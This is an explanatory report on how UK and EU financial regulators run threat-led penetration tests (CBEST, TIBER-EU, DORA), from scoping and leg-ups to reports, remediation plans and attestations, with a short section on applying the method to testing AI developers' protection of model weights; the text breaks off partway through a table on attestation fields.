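# Findings-based reporting in financial threat-led penetration testing, and its use for testing AI model weight security

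## Threat-led penetration tests and the question of a verdict

A threat-led penetration test is a covert, controlled attack on an organisation's live systems, in which hired testers copy the methods of the organisation's most likely attackers. Financial authorities in the United Kingdom and the European Union use these tests on banks, clearing houses, stock exchanges and other firms whose failure would damage the wider financial system. The UK scheme, CBEST, began in 2014, and the European framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), followed in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made the tests compulsory for selected firms since January 2025.

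At the end of a test, the firm has a list of weaknesses and must plan how to fix them. The authorities deliberately chose not to give the firm a grade, and a government that wants to test how well an AI developer protects its model weights must decide whether to do the same.

### How the test differs from an ordinary penetration test

In an ordinary penetration test, a company has specialists test a specific target, such as a website or a payment application, and report the technical flaws they find. The European Central Bank (ECB), which maintains TIBER-EU, says in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) that these tests give a detailed and useful picture of technical weaknesses, often in a single system. However, they do not cover a targeted attack on the whole organisation, including its people and procedures as well as its technology.

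A threat-led test supplies that attack. The testers work towards a flag, a target that the parties agreed in advance. They may gather employees' passwords, trick staff by email or telephone, or send someone into the firm under a false identity. The ECB includes all of these among the activities that need legal analysis beforehand. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a leg-up, meaning access or information that lets the test continue.

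The test is kept secret because much of the result depends on whether anyone inside the organisation notices it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets out the detailed rules for tests under DORA, explains that security staff who knew of a test would be more alert than on a normal working day, which would change the outcome. The parties therefore refer to the test by a code name where they can.

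The attack also runs on the firm's live systems, so it can crash them or destroy or expose data. An ordinary test on a copy of a system carries little of that risk, but it gives no information about how well the real one, with its real users and accumulated exceptions, would withstand an attack.

EU law requires both kinds of testing. Under DORA, all but the smallest firms must run suitable tests at least once a year on every system that supports a critical function. The law lists vulnerability scans, source code reviews and ordinary penetration tests among the options. A smaller group of firms must also run threat-led tests, but less often. A threat-led test follows a few attack routes in depth, so it cannot replace routine checks on everything outside those routes.

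### Who takes part

The two European texts use the same names for the participants. CBEST's vocabulary differs in places.

| Participant | Who they are | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | A bank, clearing house, insurer or similar | Hires the outside companies, bears responsibility for the test, fixes what it reveals |
| Control team (CBEST: control group) | A few senior insiders | Know of the test, manage it and can halt it |
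| Blue team | The firm's defenders, sometimes with staff of its suppliers | Defend the firm as usual, unaware of the test |
| Threat intelligence provider | An outside company | Studies the firm's likely attackers and writes the attack scenarios |
| Red team | Testers, usually from an outside company | Carry out the attack |
| Authority | A central bank or financial supervisor | Oversees the test; under TIBER-EU and DORA, through an official called the test manager |

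The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 guide for participating firms, calls for a control team made up of people at the top of the firm's chain for escalating security incidents, and usually only one expert for each system under test. When the blue team detects the intruders and raises the alarm, it then reaches someone who knows that the intruders are hired and can contain the response before the firm shuts down a payment service in response to a test.

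A firm that hires the people who will expose its weaknesses has an obvious conflict of interest. The Bank of England deals with this partly by accrediting the testing and intelligence companies. It also makes them responsible for reporting a firm they suspect of tipping off its defenders, keeping vulnerable systems out of scope or pressing for a favourable report. The EU has relaxed its requirement for outside testers. In 2018 the authorities recognised a TIBER-EU test only if outside testers had carried it out, but DORA allows a firm to use its own staff as the red team, subject to approval, as long as it brings in outsiders for every third test. The large banks that EU law classes as significant may use only outside testers, and the threat intelligence provider is always external. The European Commission also sets minimum experience for an external red team: a manager with five years in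 the field, at least two more testers with two years each, and five references from earlier work.

The European Commission strongly encourages authorities, where they have the staff, to keep test managers from supervising the same firm while the test runs. It cites the confidentiality of the test and the learning experience as reasons. This separation is also relevant to the question of grades.

### From CBEST to DORA

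In June 2013 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the UK financial system, recommended a programme to test and improve the most important firms' resilience to cyber attack. The authorities began with a questionnaire. Andrew Gracie (2014), in *Managing cyber risk*, his speech presenting CBEST to a bankers' conference, called this ultimately a self-assessment. Supervisors still needed to know how the answers compared with reality, and he said a live attack based on current intelligence would give them "a direct readout" of what a firm could withstand.

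The Bank had launched CBEST with the industry the month before, in May 2014. Participation was voluntary. A news report from around that time, ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*, put the number of institutions at 20. Gracie also told the bankers that detailed prescription would not work because any standard "etched in stone" would fall behind the technology and the threats. He added that the Bank would act against firms that had prepared badly. The Bank of England's launch notice (2014) promised standard indicators for judging how well a firm detects and responds to attacks, and workshops where the firm would review the results with testers and supervisors.

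The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority now use CBEST as a regular supervisory tool. There is no fixed interval between tests. A firm undergoes one when the regulators request it as part of their supervisory cycle, when the firm proposes one and they agree, or after an incident. The scheme was voluntary in 2014, but a large bank can now hardly decline a test, because the regulators require it of firms they consider systemically important, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. An average test takes nine to twelve months. In 2024 a companion scheme, STAR-FS, extended this testing to a wider range of firms, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025).

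Several European countries were building their own testing schemes, and a bank operating in many of them might have faced a series of incompatible tests, each expensive and each exposing sensitive information to more people. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018) was meant to avoid this duplication by offering a common method, so that authorities in one country could recognise a test overseen in another. National authorities decided whether to adopt it, and those that did published their own version (TIBER-NL in the Netherlands, TIBER-DE in Germany) and chose which firms to invite.

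DORA turned the invitation into a duty for part of the sector. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), to give the law its formal name, has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 26 requires the firms that authorities select to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, on live systems, covering several or all of their critical functions. The authority may ask a particular firm to test more or less often. The Commission's delegated regulation, in force since July 2025, settles who those firms are. Unless an assessment of its risk and importance shows that a test is not justified, the duty falls on:

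- banks that regulators have designated as systemically important, globally or nationally, and members of their groups;
- payment institutions with more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years;
- electronic money institutions above the same threshold, or with more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding;
- central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns which securities, and central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyer and seller;
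- the largest electronic trading venues, by market share;
- the largest insurers, by premiums, reserves and assets.

Authorities can add other types of firms if their risk justifies it, and the European Commission mentions crypto-asset service providers as a group to watch.

The ECB revised TIBER-EU in January 2025 to match DORA. A firm that completes a TIBER-EU test now also meets DORA's testing requirement, provided it meets the formal requirements its authority sets. Voluntary tests continue alongside the compulsory ones. The ECB gives three years as the normal interval because of the resources each test requires.

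### No pass and no fail

The Bank of England's guide describes CBEST as "not a pass/fail test" in its section on remediation, the repair of weaknesses after the test. The firm receives no grade, but it still has to carry out repairs under supervision. The regulator gives feedback on the firm's draft remediation plan, and all parties then agree revisions to it.

The statement is more prominent in TIBER-EU. The executive summary of the ECB's 2018 framework says that the test "will not result in a pass or fail" and will show all parties the firm's strengths and weaknesses, so that the firm can learn and mature. In 2025 the ECB reworked the framework around a binding law and renamed the "white team" the control team, but kept that sentence almost word for word. This is probably the best evidence that the ECB omits a grade deliberately. The 2018 framework let each country's authorities stay out,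 and a scheme that depends on goodwill has reason to avoid failing anyone. The 2025 text is also a handbook for compulsory tests, so the ECB could have added a pass mark then if it had wanted one. National authorities repeat the message to the firms they supervise. The AFM's *TIBER-EU framework*, a web page from the Dutch markets regulator that covers both voluntary and compulsory tests, tells companies that they "cannot pass or fail".

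The evidence from DORA is less direct, because its articles on threat-led testing contain no equivalent sentence. The legislators and the European Commission set out many duties but no pass mark, and no article specifies how many flags the red team must miss for the firm to succeed. The authority must approve the scope of the test, the threat intelligence report and the plan of attack, and in each case it checks whether the document is complete and allows an effective test. The firm must produce a remedy for each finding, however well it did overall. In the preamble, the Commission states that the purpose is for authorities and firms to use the test "as a learning experience".

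After a test under DORA, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the firm and its testers followed the rules. The attestation is not a pass, since a bank can receive one even if its defenders noticed nothing during the attack.

The Bank of England still expects regulators to use the reports to form a view of the firm's security, and the outside companies score the firm's abilities in threat intelligence and in detecting and responding to attacks. Under DORA, the firm's supervisor receives a summary of the findings and the remediation plans. But the schemes lack an agreed threshold for good enough security and a result that an outsider could understand without seeing the evidence.

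### Certification, model weights and the choice of output

In a binary certification scheme, the main output is a statement that an organisation does or does not meet a standard. An assessor checks the organisation against requirements written in advance and either issues a certificate or fails the organisation, which can then try again. Roadworthiness inspections for cars work this way. A customer, an insurer or a ministry can act on the certificate without understanding what lies behind it, but two organisations with the same certificate may differ a great deal, and the certificate will not show by how much.

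Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. A leading AI company's weights are the product of an enormous investment, and they are stored as files that someone can copy. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's service or knowledge. They can also train it further, including in ways that remove the safeguards the developer built in.

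A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, and may not learn of the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. A bank can cancel a stolen password, restore a crashed system from a backup and sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, but the developer cannot switch off a model that runs on someone else's machines or see what people ask of it. A court order binds only people the court can reach, and the thief can make further copies at almost no cost. The stolen model loses value as newer models appear, but this helps little if it is dangerous in the meantime.

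A government test of weight security could largely follow the method used for banks, with a covert attack on the developer's live systems that targets the weights. The way bank tests report their results is harder to adopt. After a CBEST test, UK regulators typically follow the bank's repairs for six to twelve months, sometimes longer, while the bank continues trading. A thief could use the same months to copy the weights, and would need to succeed only once. This is a reason to give the test result immediate consequences, through either a certificate that the developer can lose or a stop condition, meaning a test result, fixed in advance, that requires the developer to halt an activity until it has repaired the weakness. But a pass would also have to support a larger conclusion than it does for a car, because it would rest on the failure of one red team, working within a limited time and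 within the law, to do something that a foreign intelligence service might attempt for years.

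## Setting the targets, running the attack and reporting what happened

The authorities do not give a tested firm an overall verdict, but a threat-led test produces many smaller yes-or-no results, such as whether the red team reached a flag and whether the blue team noticed a particular step. How much these results mean depends on the targets, the attackers to imitate and the help the testers could receive during the test, all of which the firm and the authority agreed beforehand.

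European and UK tests go through much the same stages at different speeds. The table compares the European Commission's and the ECB's limits and estimates with the Bank of England's indicative durations.

| Stage | DORA and TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation: control team, scope, hiring of testers | At most 6 months | About 6 weeks |
| Threat intelligence and scenarios | About 4 to 6 weeks | About 10 weeks |
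| Red team's test plan | About 2 to 3 weeks | Begun during threat intelligence, finished in the testing phase |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, including final planning, scoring and review |
| Closure | At most 10 weeks for the teams' reports and joint exercises, then at most 8 for the summary and remediation plan | About 4 weeks |

A European firm that takes all the time allowed for preparation and closure needs 62 to 65 weeks even with the shortest permitted attack, plus the time the authority takes to assess the reports. The Bank of England's estimates for the CBEST stages add up to 34 weeks, a little less than an average test takes in practice. The Bank warns firms not to treat these estimates as a fixed schedule, and a firm must plan for more than 14 weeks of testing if the agreed scope needs it.

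### Functions and flags

Planning starts with the firm's functions and then identifies the computer systems that support them. EU law treats a function, such as a bank's payment service, as critical or important if its disruption would seriously damage the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the terms of its licence. Within six months of the authority's notification, the firm must submit a document that lists all such functions, gives a reason for including each one in the test or leaving it out, and names the systems behind those it includes. The European Commission tells firms to consider, among other things, how far the rest of the financial sector depends on a function and whether a substitute exists. The ECB suggests a maximum of about ten functions per test. The firm's management body and the authority must both approve the document.

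In the UK, the regulator first names the services to test. The firm then proposes the systems that support them and justifies its proposal with an impact assessment, and the two agree on what the testers will try to do to each system. A UK firm therefore has less opportunity to leave out a service it knows is weak, although it could still propose the stronger systems behind that service.

Under TIBER-EU, the control team turns this scope into targets by setting at least one flag for each system. Each flag concerns the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the red team has to show that it could read protected data, alter records or stop the service. It may use any part of the firm's IT infrastructure to reach the flag, as a real intruder would. A flag also has to be concrete enough for the firm and the testers to agree later on whether the red team reached it. For example,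 "create a payment and approve it" is easier to verify than "compromise the payment system".

Testers may not attack every function in scope. Which functions they attack depends on the threat intelligence and the path the attack takes, according to the ECB. A report on a test with ten functions in scope may therefore contain evidence about only a few of them.

### Threat intelligence and scenarios

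The threat intelligence provider investigates what an attacker could find out about the firm. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, software with known weaknesses, careless posts by employees, information for sale on criminal markets and, where relevant, ways into the firm's buildings. The Bank of England asks providers to avoid direct contact with the firm's systems as far as possible at this stage, because the defenders might notice.

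A real attacker may spend months on such research and can break the law while doing it. The provider has only weeks and must stay within the law, so the firm partly compensates by giving it an overview of the systems in scope, examples of recent attacks and perhaps the intelligence report from an earlier test. Testers call this a "grey box" approach, as opposed to a "black box" test, in which they start with no information. The ECB limits the help to information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits, so the result depends on an assumption about what the attacker would know.

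If the provider finds a serious weakness while it is still doing research, under CBEST it must tell the control team at once. The firm may repair the weakness without waiting for the test, but it should then discuss the repair with the red team and tell the regulator. The red team can simulate the weakness as if it were still open, so that the early disclosure does not put the testers at a disadvantage. If the red team reaches a flag this way, the result gives some evidence about the systems behind the weakness, although a real attacker could no longer get in through it.

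The provider draws up a list of possible attack scenarios from its research. DORA requires the head of the control team to select at least three, taking into account the provider's recommendation, the test manager's views and the red team's opinion on what is feasible. The proposed scenarios must differ in the attackers they imitate and the methods they use. At least one scenario in the provider's final report must threaten the availability of a service, at least one the integrity of data and at least one the confidentiality of information.

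At most one of the selected scenarios may depart from current threat intelligence. The ECB calls it "scenario-X". The Bank of Finland's *TIBER-FI Procedures and Guidelines* (2025), the Finnish version of the framework, gives the example of a firm whose unusual mix of technology opens a route that no known attacker has used. The limit keeps most of the test tied to evidence about real attackers, but it also restricts that part of the test to methods already seen in real attacks.

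In every CBEST test, the parties must discuss attacks by malicious insiders and through suppliers. Some other scenarios are hard to run. Flooding a bank's live services with traffic until they fail would do the damage that the test is meant to prevent, and the Bank of England gives this as an example of a threat that may fall outside a test. For destructive attacks, the control team may let the testers reach a position from which they could do the damage, then stop them. The test then shows that they could reach that position, but not how the firm would have coped with the destruction.

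### The test plan and its success criteria

The red team turns the selected scenarios into a plan, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) describes as the common basis for everything that follows. The plan names the attacker to imitate in each scenario, the flags, the techniques that the testers may and may not use, and the ethical limits on deceiving employees. It also includes a schedule with separate phases for getting into the firm's systems, moving through them, and acting on the target before leaving. For each expected route, the plan lists possible leg-ups and the deadlines for providing them.

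CBEST plans are more explicit about what counts as success. For every step of an attack, the Bank of England wants the plan to state:

- what must be in place before the step can begin;
- the action or flag that the testers are aiming at;
- the success criterion, or the result they expect;
- the leg-up that the control team might give, and the conditions for requesting it;
- the expected timing of each leg-up.

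So each step has a pass mark, even though the test as a whole has none. The criterion describes the attacker's success, so a step the red team passes is a bad result for the firm. The plan has no rule for combining the step results into a verdict on the firm.

### At least twelve weeks of attack

Once the authority and the control team have approved the plan, the red team has at least 12 weeks to carry out the attack. It can run the scenarios one after another or at the same time, and it doesn't have to follow the plan exactly. If a route closes, the ECB expects the testers to look for another, as a capable attacker would. The control team and the test manager must approve changes to the plan, including changes to its flags, target systems or timetable. The testers log all their actions.

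They report their progress to both at least once a week. A CBEST update covers the flags they have captured, those they have not, and any point where they may need help. The regulator or test manager therefore hears about most results as they happen, months before reading a report.

When a defender notices the attack, the test can usually continue. The control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which needs the test manager's approval. If the test can no longer be kept secret, the European Commission allows a limited joint exercise as a last resort, in which the red team and the blue team work together. In one version, "catch-and-release", the testers continue their scenario, let the defenders catch them and then resume. The time spent on this counts towards the 12 weeks, so two tests of equal length may include quite different amounts of covert attack. The test summary must state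 whether the test included such an exercise and under what conditions.

The control team can also suspend the attack if it threatens data or an important service. If the testers find a critical weakness, the firm may start fixing it during the test, in consultation with the test manager. The attack phase ends when the control team, the testers, the intelligence provider and the test manager agree to end it.

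### Leg-ups and conditional results

EU rules allow leg-ups only where the red team has no other reasonable way to continue, because time is short or the firm has defended itself well. The Norwegian security company mnemonic complains in *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that the TIBER documents often fail to explain when or how to use leg-ups. It advises giving the least help that will work and documenting it rigorously.

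This example is invented, but it follows the European rules. In the scenario, a criminal group wants to send money out of a bank. The flag is to create and approve a payment in the bank's payment system to an account that the control team has set up for the test.

1. **Entry.** The testers send employees an email with a link to a false supplier website. One employee enters a password and a login code, and by the end of week 2 the testers control an office computer.
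2. **Movement.** The payment system sits on a separate network behind a gateway that demands a physical security key. The testers try to get through for five weeks and fail. One attempt triggers an alert, but an analyst takes it for a colleague's mistake and closes it.
3. **Leg-up.** The deadline in the plan passes at the end of week 7, and the testers ask for the help that the plan foresaw: the login and key of an ordinary payments clerk. The control team and the test manager approve. The control team created the account weeks earlier through the usual process for new staff, so that nobody would become suspicious.
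4. **Target.** A clerk can create payments but cannot approve them. In a shared folder the testers find a supervisor's password, and in week 11 they use it to approve the payment that they created as the clerk.

The bank's record of this scenario might look as follows.

| Weeks | Step | Criterion for the red team | Result | Blue team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Entry | Control an office computer from outside | Met | No alert |
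| 3–7 | Movement | Log in to the payment network | Not met | One alert, closed as a staff error |
| 8 | Leg-up | None | Control team provides a clerk's login and key | Unaware |
| 8–11 | Target | Create and approve a payment | Met, after the leg-up | No alert |

The red team captured the flag only after somebody gave it a clerk's access. The test shows that a person with that access could send a fraudulent payment, but not that an outsider could, since the gateway stopped this team for five weeks. How worried the bank should be depends on how hard it would be to get a clerk's access by bribing a clerk, stealing a key, or searching for a flaw in the gateway for a year. The test did not measure this, because the leg-up replaced those steps.

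Without the leg-up, the scenario would have ended at the gateway, the testers would have recorded the flag as not reached, and the supervisor's password would still be in the shared folder. A scheme that counted flags towards a pass would therefore need a rule for flags reached with a leg-up. Otherwise, firms would have a reason to refuse the help that makes the test informative.

The ECB says a leg-up should not give the testers direct access to the flag or switch off a security control. In the example, the control team could not have handed over the supervisor's login, because that would have left little to test.

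Every leg-up goes into the log, and both the red team's report and the later summary have to list the ones used. Under CBEST, the testers also need the regulator's agreement and must note the help in their report. However, the European Commission lists "flags reached and not reached" and "leg-ups granted" as separate items, and does not ask the testers to state which flags depended on which leg-up. A reader who looks only at the list of flags would treat the invented bank's result as equivalent to one that a red team achieved without help. A careful report links each flag to any leg-up it depended on, as the last row of the table does.

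### Scores that the firm cannot vet

Under CBEST, the outside companies give scores for threat intelligence and for detection and response, which come closer to a grade. The companies start scoring only after the attack, because questioning the security staff during it might alert them to it.

For threat intelligence, the firm scores itself against a set of indicators and collects evidence for each score. It then presents the evidence to the intelligence provider, which challenges the scores against what it expects from similar firms. They review the final scores together, and a certified manager from the provider validates them. The red team follows broadly the same procedure for detection and response. It interviews the people who monitor the firm's systems and handle incidents, and the result is due within two weeks of the attack ending.

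The firm supplies evidence and can argue about a score, but it has no right to vet the results before the regulator receives them. The Bank of England stresses that this is not self-certification and describes the detection and response result as the red team's "unbiased opinion". It is more cautious about the exercise as a whole, calling it an objective assessment only "to the extent that CBEST can be used for such an assessment".

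These scores complement the list of flags. A red team may reach its target by luck, or through one forgotten server in an otherwise well-defended bank, and a score for detection covers more than that single route. But the score also depends more on judgement, because the scorer compares the firm with what they expect similar firms to be able to do. The European Commission's lists of what test reports must contain include the severity of each weakness, but no scores for the firm's overall ability.

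### Two accounts of the same attack

After the attack, the head of the control team tells the blue team that a test took place. Under DORA, three documents then record what happened:

- **The red team report**, due within four weeks, covers the systems attacked, the flags reached and not reached, the attack paths and techniques that worked and those that did not, and any leg-ups. It also describes each finding with its severity, the root causes of successful attacks, and recommended repairs in order of priority.
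- **The blue team report**, due within ten weeks of the end of the attack, goes through the same steps from the defenders' side. For each step it lists the actions they detected and the matching log entries. The defenders add their own analysis of root causes and their opinion of the testers' findings.
- **The test summary** is due within eight weeks of the authority's confirmation that the other two reports are complete. It contains the agreed scope with the reasons for it, the scenarios, the flags captured and not captured, the detections, the leg-ups, the findings with their severity and root causes, and an outline of the repairs.

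The blue team's account matters because the testers do not know what the defenders saw. In the invented bank, the testers can report that nobody stopped them at the gateway, but only the defenders' records show that the gateway raised an alert and an analyst dismissed it. That analyst needs better training or more time. If the records contain no trace of the testers opening the shared folder, the bank also needs to add monitoring for that folder.

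The firm itself writes the summary that its supervisor will read, and the authority must approve it. The test manager has also received both teams' reports, so the firm cannot easily leave an awkward flag out of the summary.

In the UK, the red team delivers a draft report sooner, generally within two weeks of finishing. It includes one summary for the board and another for technical managers, then the findings and how far the testers got in each scenario. The Bank of England or its fellow regulator then holds a workshop with the firm and both outside companies. At the workshop, the testers also estimate what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. This estimate is not a test result, but it is the only part of the record that directly addresses the difference between a hired team with a deadline and an attacker without one. The firm can point out inaccuracies in the draft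 at the workshop or in earlier discussions with the regulator.

### Replaying the attack together

European rules also require the two teams to meet for a replay within ten weeks of the end of the attack. They go through what each side did, step by step, on a common timeline. According to the Bank of Finland, the replay usually consists of one or more workshops. The testers explain how each technique worked, and the defenders can ask what would have stopped it. At the invented bank, the analyst who closed the alert would learn what it had meant, and the testers could show which details distinguished their login attempt from a colleague's mistake.

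After the attack, the red and blue teams work together on questions it left unanswered, in an exercise called purple teaming. They may discuss other routes of attack or try them on live systems. They may also take up a scenario the testers could not finish. An obvious question for the bank is whether someone could get past the gateway by persuading the help desk to issue a replacement key.

The ECB advises firms to wait until after these exercises to remove the testers' tools and reset the passwords the testers obtained, which makes it easier to repeat a step exactly. What the teams learn goes into the test summary and the remediation plan. It differs from the results of the covert attack because defenders who know an attack is coming can show that a control works, but not that they would have noticed the attack on an ordinary day.

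### What the authority does not read

A criminal could use a complete red team report to rob the bank, and an authority that collected such reports from every large bank would become an attractive target. The schemes therefore remove details before the reports reach the authority.

In the UK, the firm normally removes personal information from the reports, such as names and email addresses, and technical evidence, such as server names, internet addresses and the commands the testers typed. Under DORA, the reports must leave out sensitive information only if the authority's test manager asks for this. The European Commission defines sensitive information broadly, as information that someone could readily use to attack the firm, along with intellectual property, confidential business data and personal data whose exposure could do harm.

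The authority would still learn that a supervisor's password was in a shared folder and let the testers approve a payment, but not whose password it was or where the folder is. That is enough to decide whether the bank must change how it stores passwords, but not to check whether the testers' account is correct. For that, the authority has to rely on what it heard in the weekly meetings and on the testers' professional standards.

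The Bank of England's standard contract clauses commit the firm to avoiding unnecessary redaction and let the regulator demand the outside companies' draft and final documents, along with the supporting information. A firm that persuaded the testers to soften a finding between drafts would risk the regulator asking for both versions.

### How a firm can spoil its own test

A firm that wants a flattering result can narrow the scope by describing a fragile service as unimportant or arguing that an old system is too delicate to attack. In Europe, the firm must explain every exclusion and submit the explanation for approval, but this works only if the test manager knows the business well enough to object. Scope can also shrink without bad intent, because banks run many functions on suppliers' systems and a supplier may refuse testing that its contract does not allow. The ECB recommends that firms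 write permission for such tests into their service contracts.

Warning the defenders is easier and harder to prove, since one remark to the right manager may be enough to put more people on the night shift. CBEST requires the control team to report a suspected leak to the regulator immediately. Under TIBER-EU, the test manager can declare a test invalid if somebody has compromised its secrecy, if there are strong signs of foul play, or if the testers repeatedly fail to do their job. The authority then issues no attestation, and authorities in other countries will not recognise the test. The firm may still continue the test for its own benefit. The test manager should warn the firm early enough to fix the problem, if it can be fixed.

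The ECB sees a related problem with using the firm's own staff as testers. They already know which of their actions the defenders can detect, so the attack is less realistic even if everyone behaves honestly. The ECB recommends adding at least an experienced outside manager to such a team.

Outside testers are open to pressure because the firm may hire them again, and under both schemes the firm receives their report before the authority does. The Bank of England requires testers to report a firm they suspect of manipulation, and this duty therefore also covers tampering with the final reports. The firm, in turn, must report manipulation by a provider to CREST, the membership body for security companies that handles CBEST accreditation.

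The European Commission imposes no matching duty on testers in its detailed rules and relies on the test manager to notice. The UK rule has a weakness too, since a company that reports its client will probably lose that client. But under it, testers can tell a manager who pressures them to keep quiet that doing so would risk breaking their accreditation scheme's rules.

None of these rules deals well with delay. A control team that takes three weeks to arrange a login has used up a quarter of the minimum attack period, and if the testers then run out of time to reach a flag, the defence appears to have succeeded. The delay is often innocent, because secretly creating an account inside a large bank takes time. The Bank of Finland includes difficulty producing effective leg-ups in time among the ordinary risks of a test, and the ECB tells control teams to prepare them in advance. The log should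 show when the testers asked for help and when they received it, so that readers can tell whether the bank defended a flag or the testers had no time to attempt it.

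## Remediation plans, attestations and supervisory follow-up

A threat-led test produces a remediation plan, in which the firm commits to repairs, and an attestation, in which the authority confirms that the test followed the rules. Neither contains a judgement on how secure the firm is, though an outsider might take them for a result. The supervisor forms that judgement separately, and mostly in private.

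### The timetable after the attack

For tests under DORA, the European Commission sets deadlines for the firm and its testers, but not for the authority's work or for completing the repairs.

| When | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| End of the attack | The defenders learn that a test took place | Head of the control team |
| By week 4 | Red team report | Testers |
| By week 10 | Blue team report and replay of the attack | Blue team and testers |
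| No deadline | Check that both reports contain the required information | Authority |
| Within 8 weeks of the authority's confirmation | Test summary and remediation plan | Firm |
| No deadline | Attestation | Authority |
| On dates that the firm proposes | Repairs | Firm |

The summary and the plan have the same eight-week deadline. If the authority needed a month to check the reports, the plan could arrive about 22 weeks after the attack and still be on time.

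That is a long time to leave a dangerous weakness open, so a firm may repair critical ones while the test is still running. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the large euro area banks it supervises directly, explains how to do this while keeping the test secret. If the testers find something that puts the bank in imminent danger, the control team immediately tells the people who can repair it and discusses the next steps with the test manager. The team should describe the weakness fully but reveal no more about the test than necessary. At the invented bank, where the testers approved a payment with a supervisor's password, the control team could tell the payments department that the password was in a shared folder without saying who found it. The weakness would still go into the plan, because the Commission requires an entry for every finding.

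UK firms usually have a remediation plan sooner. They start drafting it after the workshop on the testers' report, and the Bank of England estimates that the closing phase takes about four weeks.

### What the plan must contain

The European Commission requires five elements for each finding. The table applies them to the password at the invented bank.

| Required element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
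| Description of the shortcoming | A payments clerk could open a file containing a payments supervisor's password and use it to approve a payment |
| Proposed measures, their priority and expected completion | Immediately: delete the file and change the password. Within three months: require a physical key for every approval. Within six months: search all shared folders for passwords and add an alert for unusual approvals |
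| Root cause analysis | The bank takes two weeks to give a stand-in the right to approve payments, so payments supervisors share a password when one of them is away |
| Staff or functions responsible | Head of payments for the stand-in procedure, head of IT security for the technical measures |
| Risks of not acting and, where relevant, of acting | Without the repair, anyone with a clerk's access could send money out of the bank. With it, a payments supervisor who loses a key could hold up urgent payments |

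The right repair depends on the root cause. If the bank only deleted the file, its payments supervisors would still need a way to cover for one another, and somebody would probably write down the new password too. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) similarly advises firms to update the systems that the test showed to be out of date and to strengthen the process that should have updated them.

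The ECB expects one person at management level to own the whole plan. Each finding also needs its own owner and a closing date that reflects its severity. However, neither the ECB nor the Commission sets a number of days for each severity level, so a firm can propose nine months for a serious weakness if it considers that reasonable.

The ECB also allows a firm not to repair a finding immediately if the risk is within the firm's "risk appetite" (the amount of risk it has decided to accept) or if the repair would cost far more than it is worth. The firm must justify the decision. This is sensible for a minor flaw in a system due to be replaced next year, but less reassuring for a serious flaw, because a bank's risk appetite reflects its own losses from an attack, which may be much smaller than the losses to everyone who depends on its payment service.

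The authority has less formal control over the remediation plan than over the test. Under the Commission's rules, the authority must approve the test summary, but the firm only has to provide the plan. For large banks, the ECB has the control team write the plan and holds the bank's management body accountable for it, while the test manager and the authority are informed about it. A European supervisor can still object to a weak plan, but it does so later, through ordinary supervision, whereas UK regulators agree the plan with the firm.

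### One finding from discovery to closure

The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Remediation Plan Template* (2024), written for CBEST's companion scheme, contains a worked example that follows a finding further than the European documents do. The finding concerns software that issues digital certificates, which a firm's computers accept as proof of a user's identity. One set of rules for issuing them was too permissive, so an ordinary user could exploit it to steal credentials, gain higher privileges and keep long-term access to the network.

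The firm in the example traces the problem to the day it installed the software, when it used the vendor's recommended settings and nobody tested them. Security researchers already knew about this type of weakness, but the firm had not planned to test the software until the following year. Based on this root cause analysis, the firm changes how it checks vendors' settings and how it decides what its own testers should examine next.

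The plan divides the repairs into stages and estimates how far each will reduce the risk.

| Stage | Main repairs | Firm's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Already complete | Remove the faulty rules that the testers exploited | Critical to high |
| Tactical | Find every copy of the software in the group, stop new installations, create an alert for this kind of misuse | High to medium |
| Strategic | Redesign how the firm designs and checks certificates, and add suitable attack techniques to its internal red team's regular exercises | Medium to low |

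The testers rated the finding critical, but the firm rates it high, saying it has already corrected the settings and other controls are working. The plan shows both ratings and the firm's reasons, which makes it harder for a firm to play down a finding without the regulator noticing.

It also has to consider whether the same weakness exists elsewhere. In the example, the finding concerned users in one area, but earlier work had shown the problem was common across the organisation. The repairs therefore cover all staff, including those whose systems the testers never touched.

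The final "low" is a target, and someone has to check whether the firm has reached it. The template assigns each finding to a senior executive and a technical owner, then to a reviewer from technology risk management, and finally to internal audit or an independent provider for validation, each with a due date. In its 2025 review of CBEST tests, the Bank of England says firms should check whether they have installed a repair, whether it works in practice and whether it reduces their exposure. For the new alert in the example, the obvious check is to repeat the attack and see whether the alert appears.

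UK regulators usually monitor remediation for six to twelve months. During this time, the firm sends updates and formally confirms when it has closed each action. Under STAR-FS, the firm must agree any change to the actions, dates or owners with the regulator. A decision to accept a risk needs an expiry date and a plan for reconsidering it if the business or the threats change.

Closure therefore rests mainly on the firm's own confirmation and on checks it arranges, rather than on another covert attack. A finding may also be closed too early. The Bank of England asks firms to explain weaknesses they had not already identified, and one explanation it suggests is that they must reopen a finding they had closed.

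The European Commission sets no standard period for following up on remediation. The supervisor decides how closely to monitor it, and the next mandatory test normally comes three years after the last.

### What the attestation certifies

The attestation is the only document in the process that resembles a certificate. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) includes a template for tests under DORA, with the fields the Commission requires.

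| Field | What the authority enters | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | Dates of the notification letter and of the test summary's delivery | How long the process took, including the paperwork |
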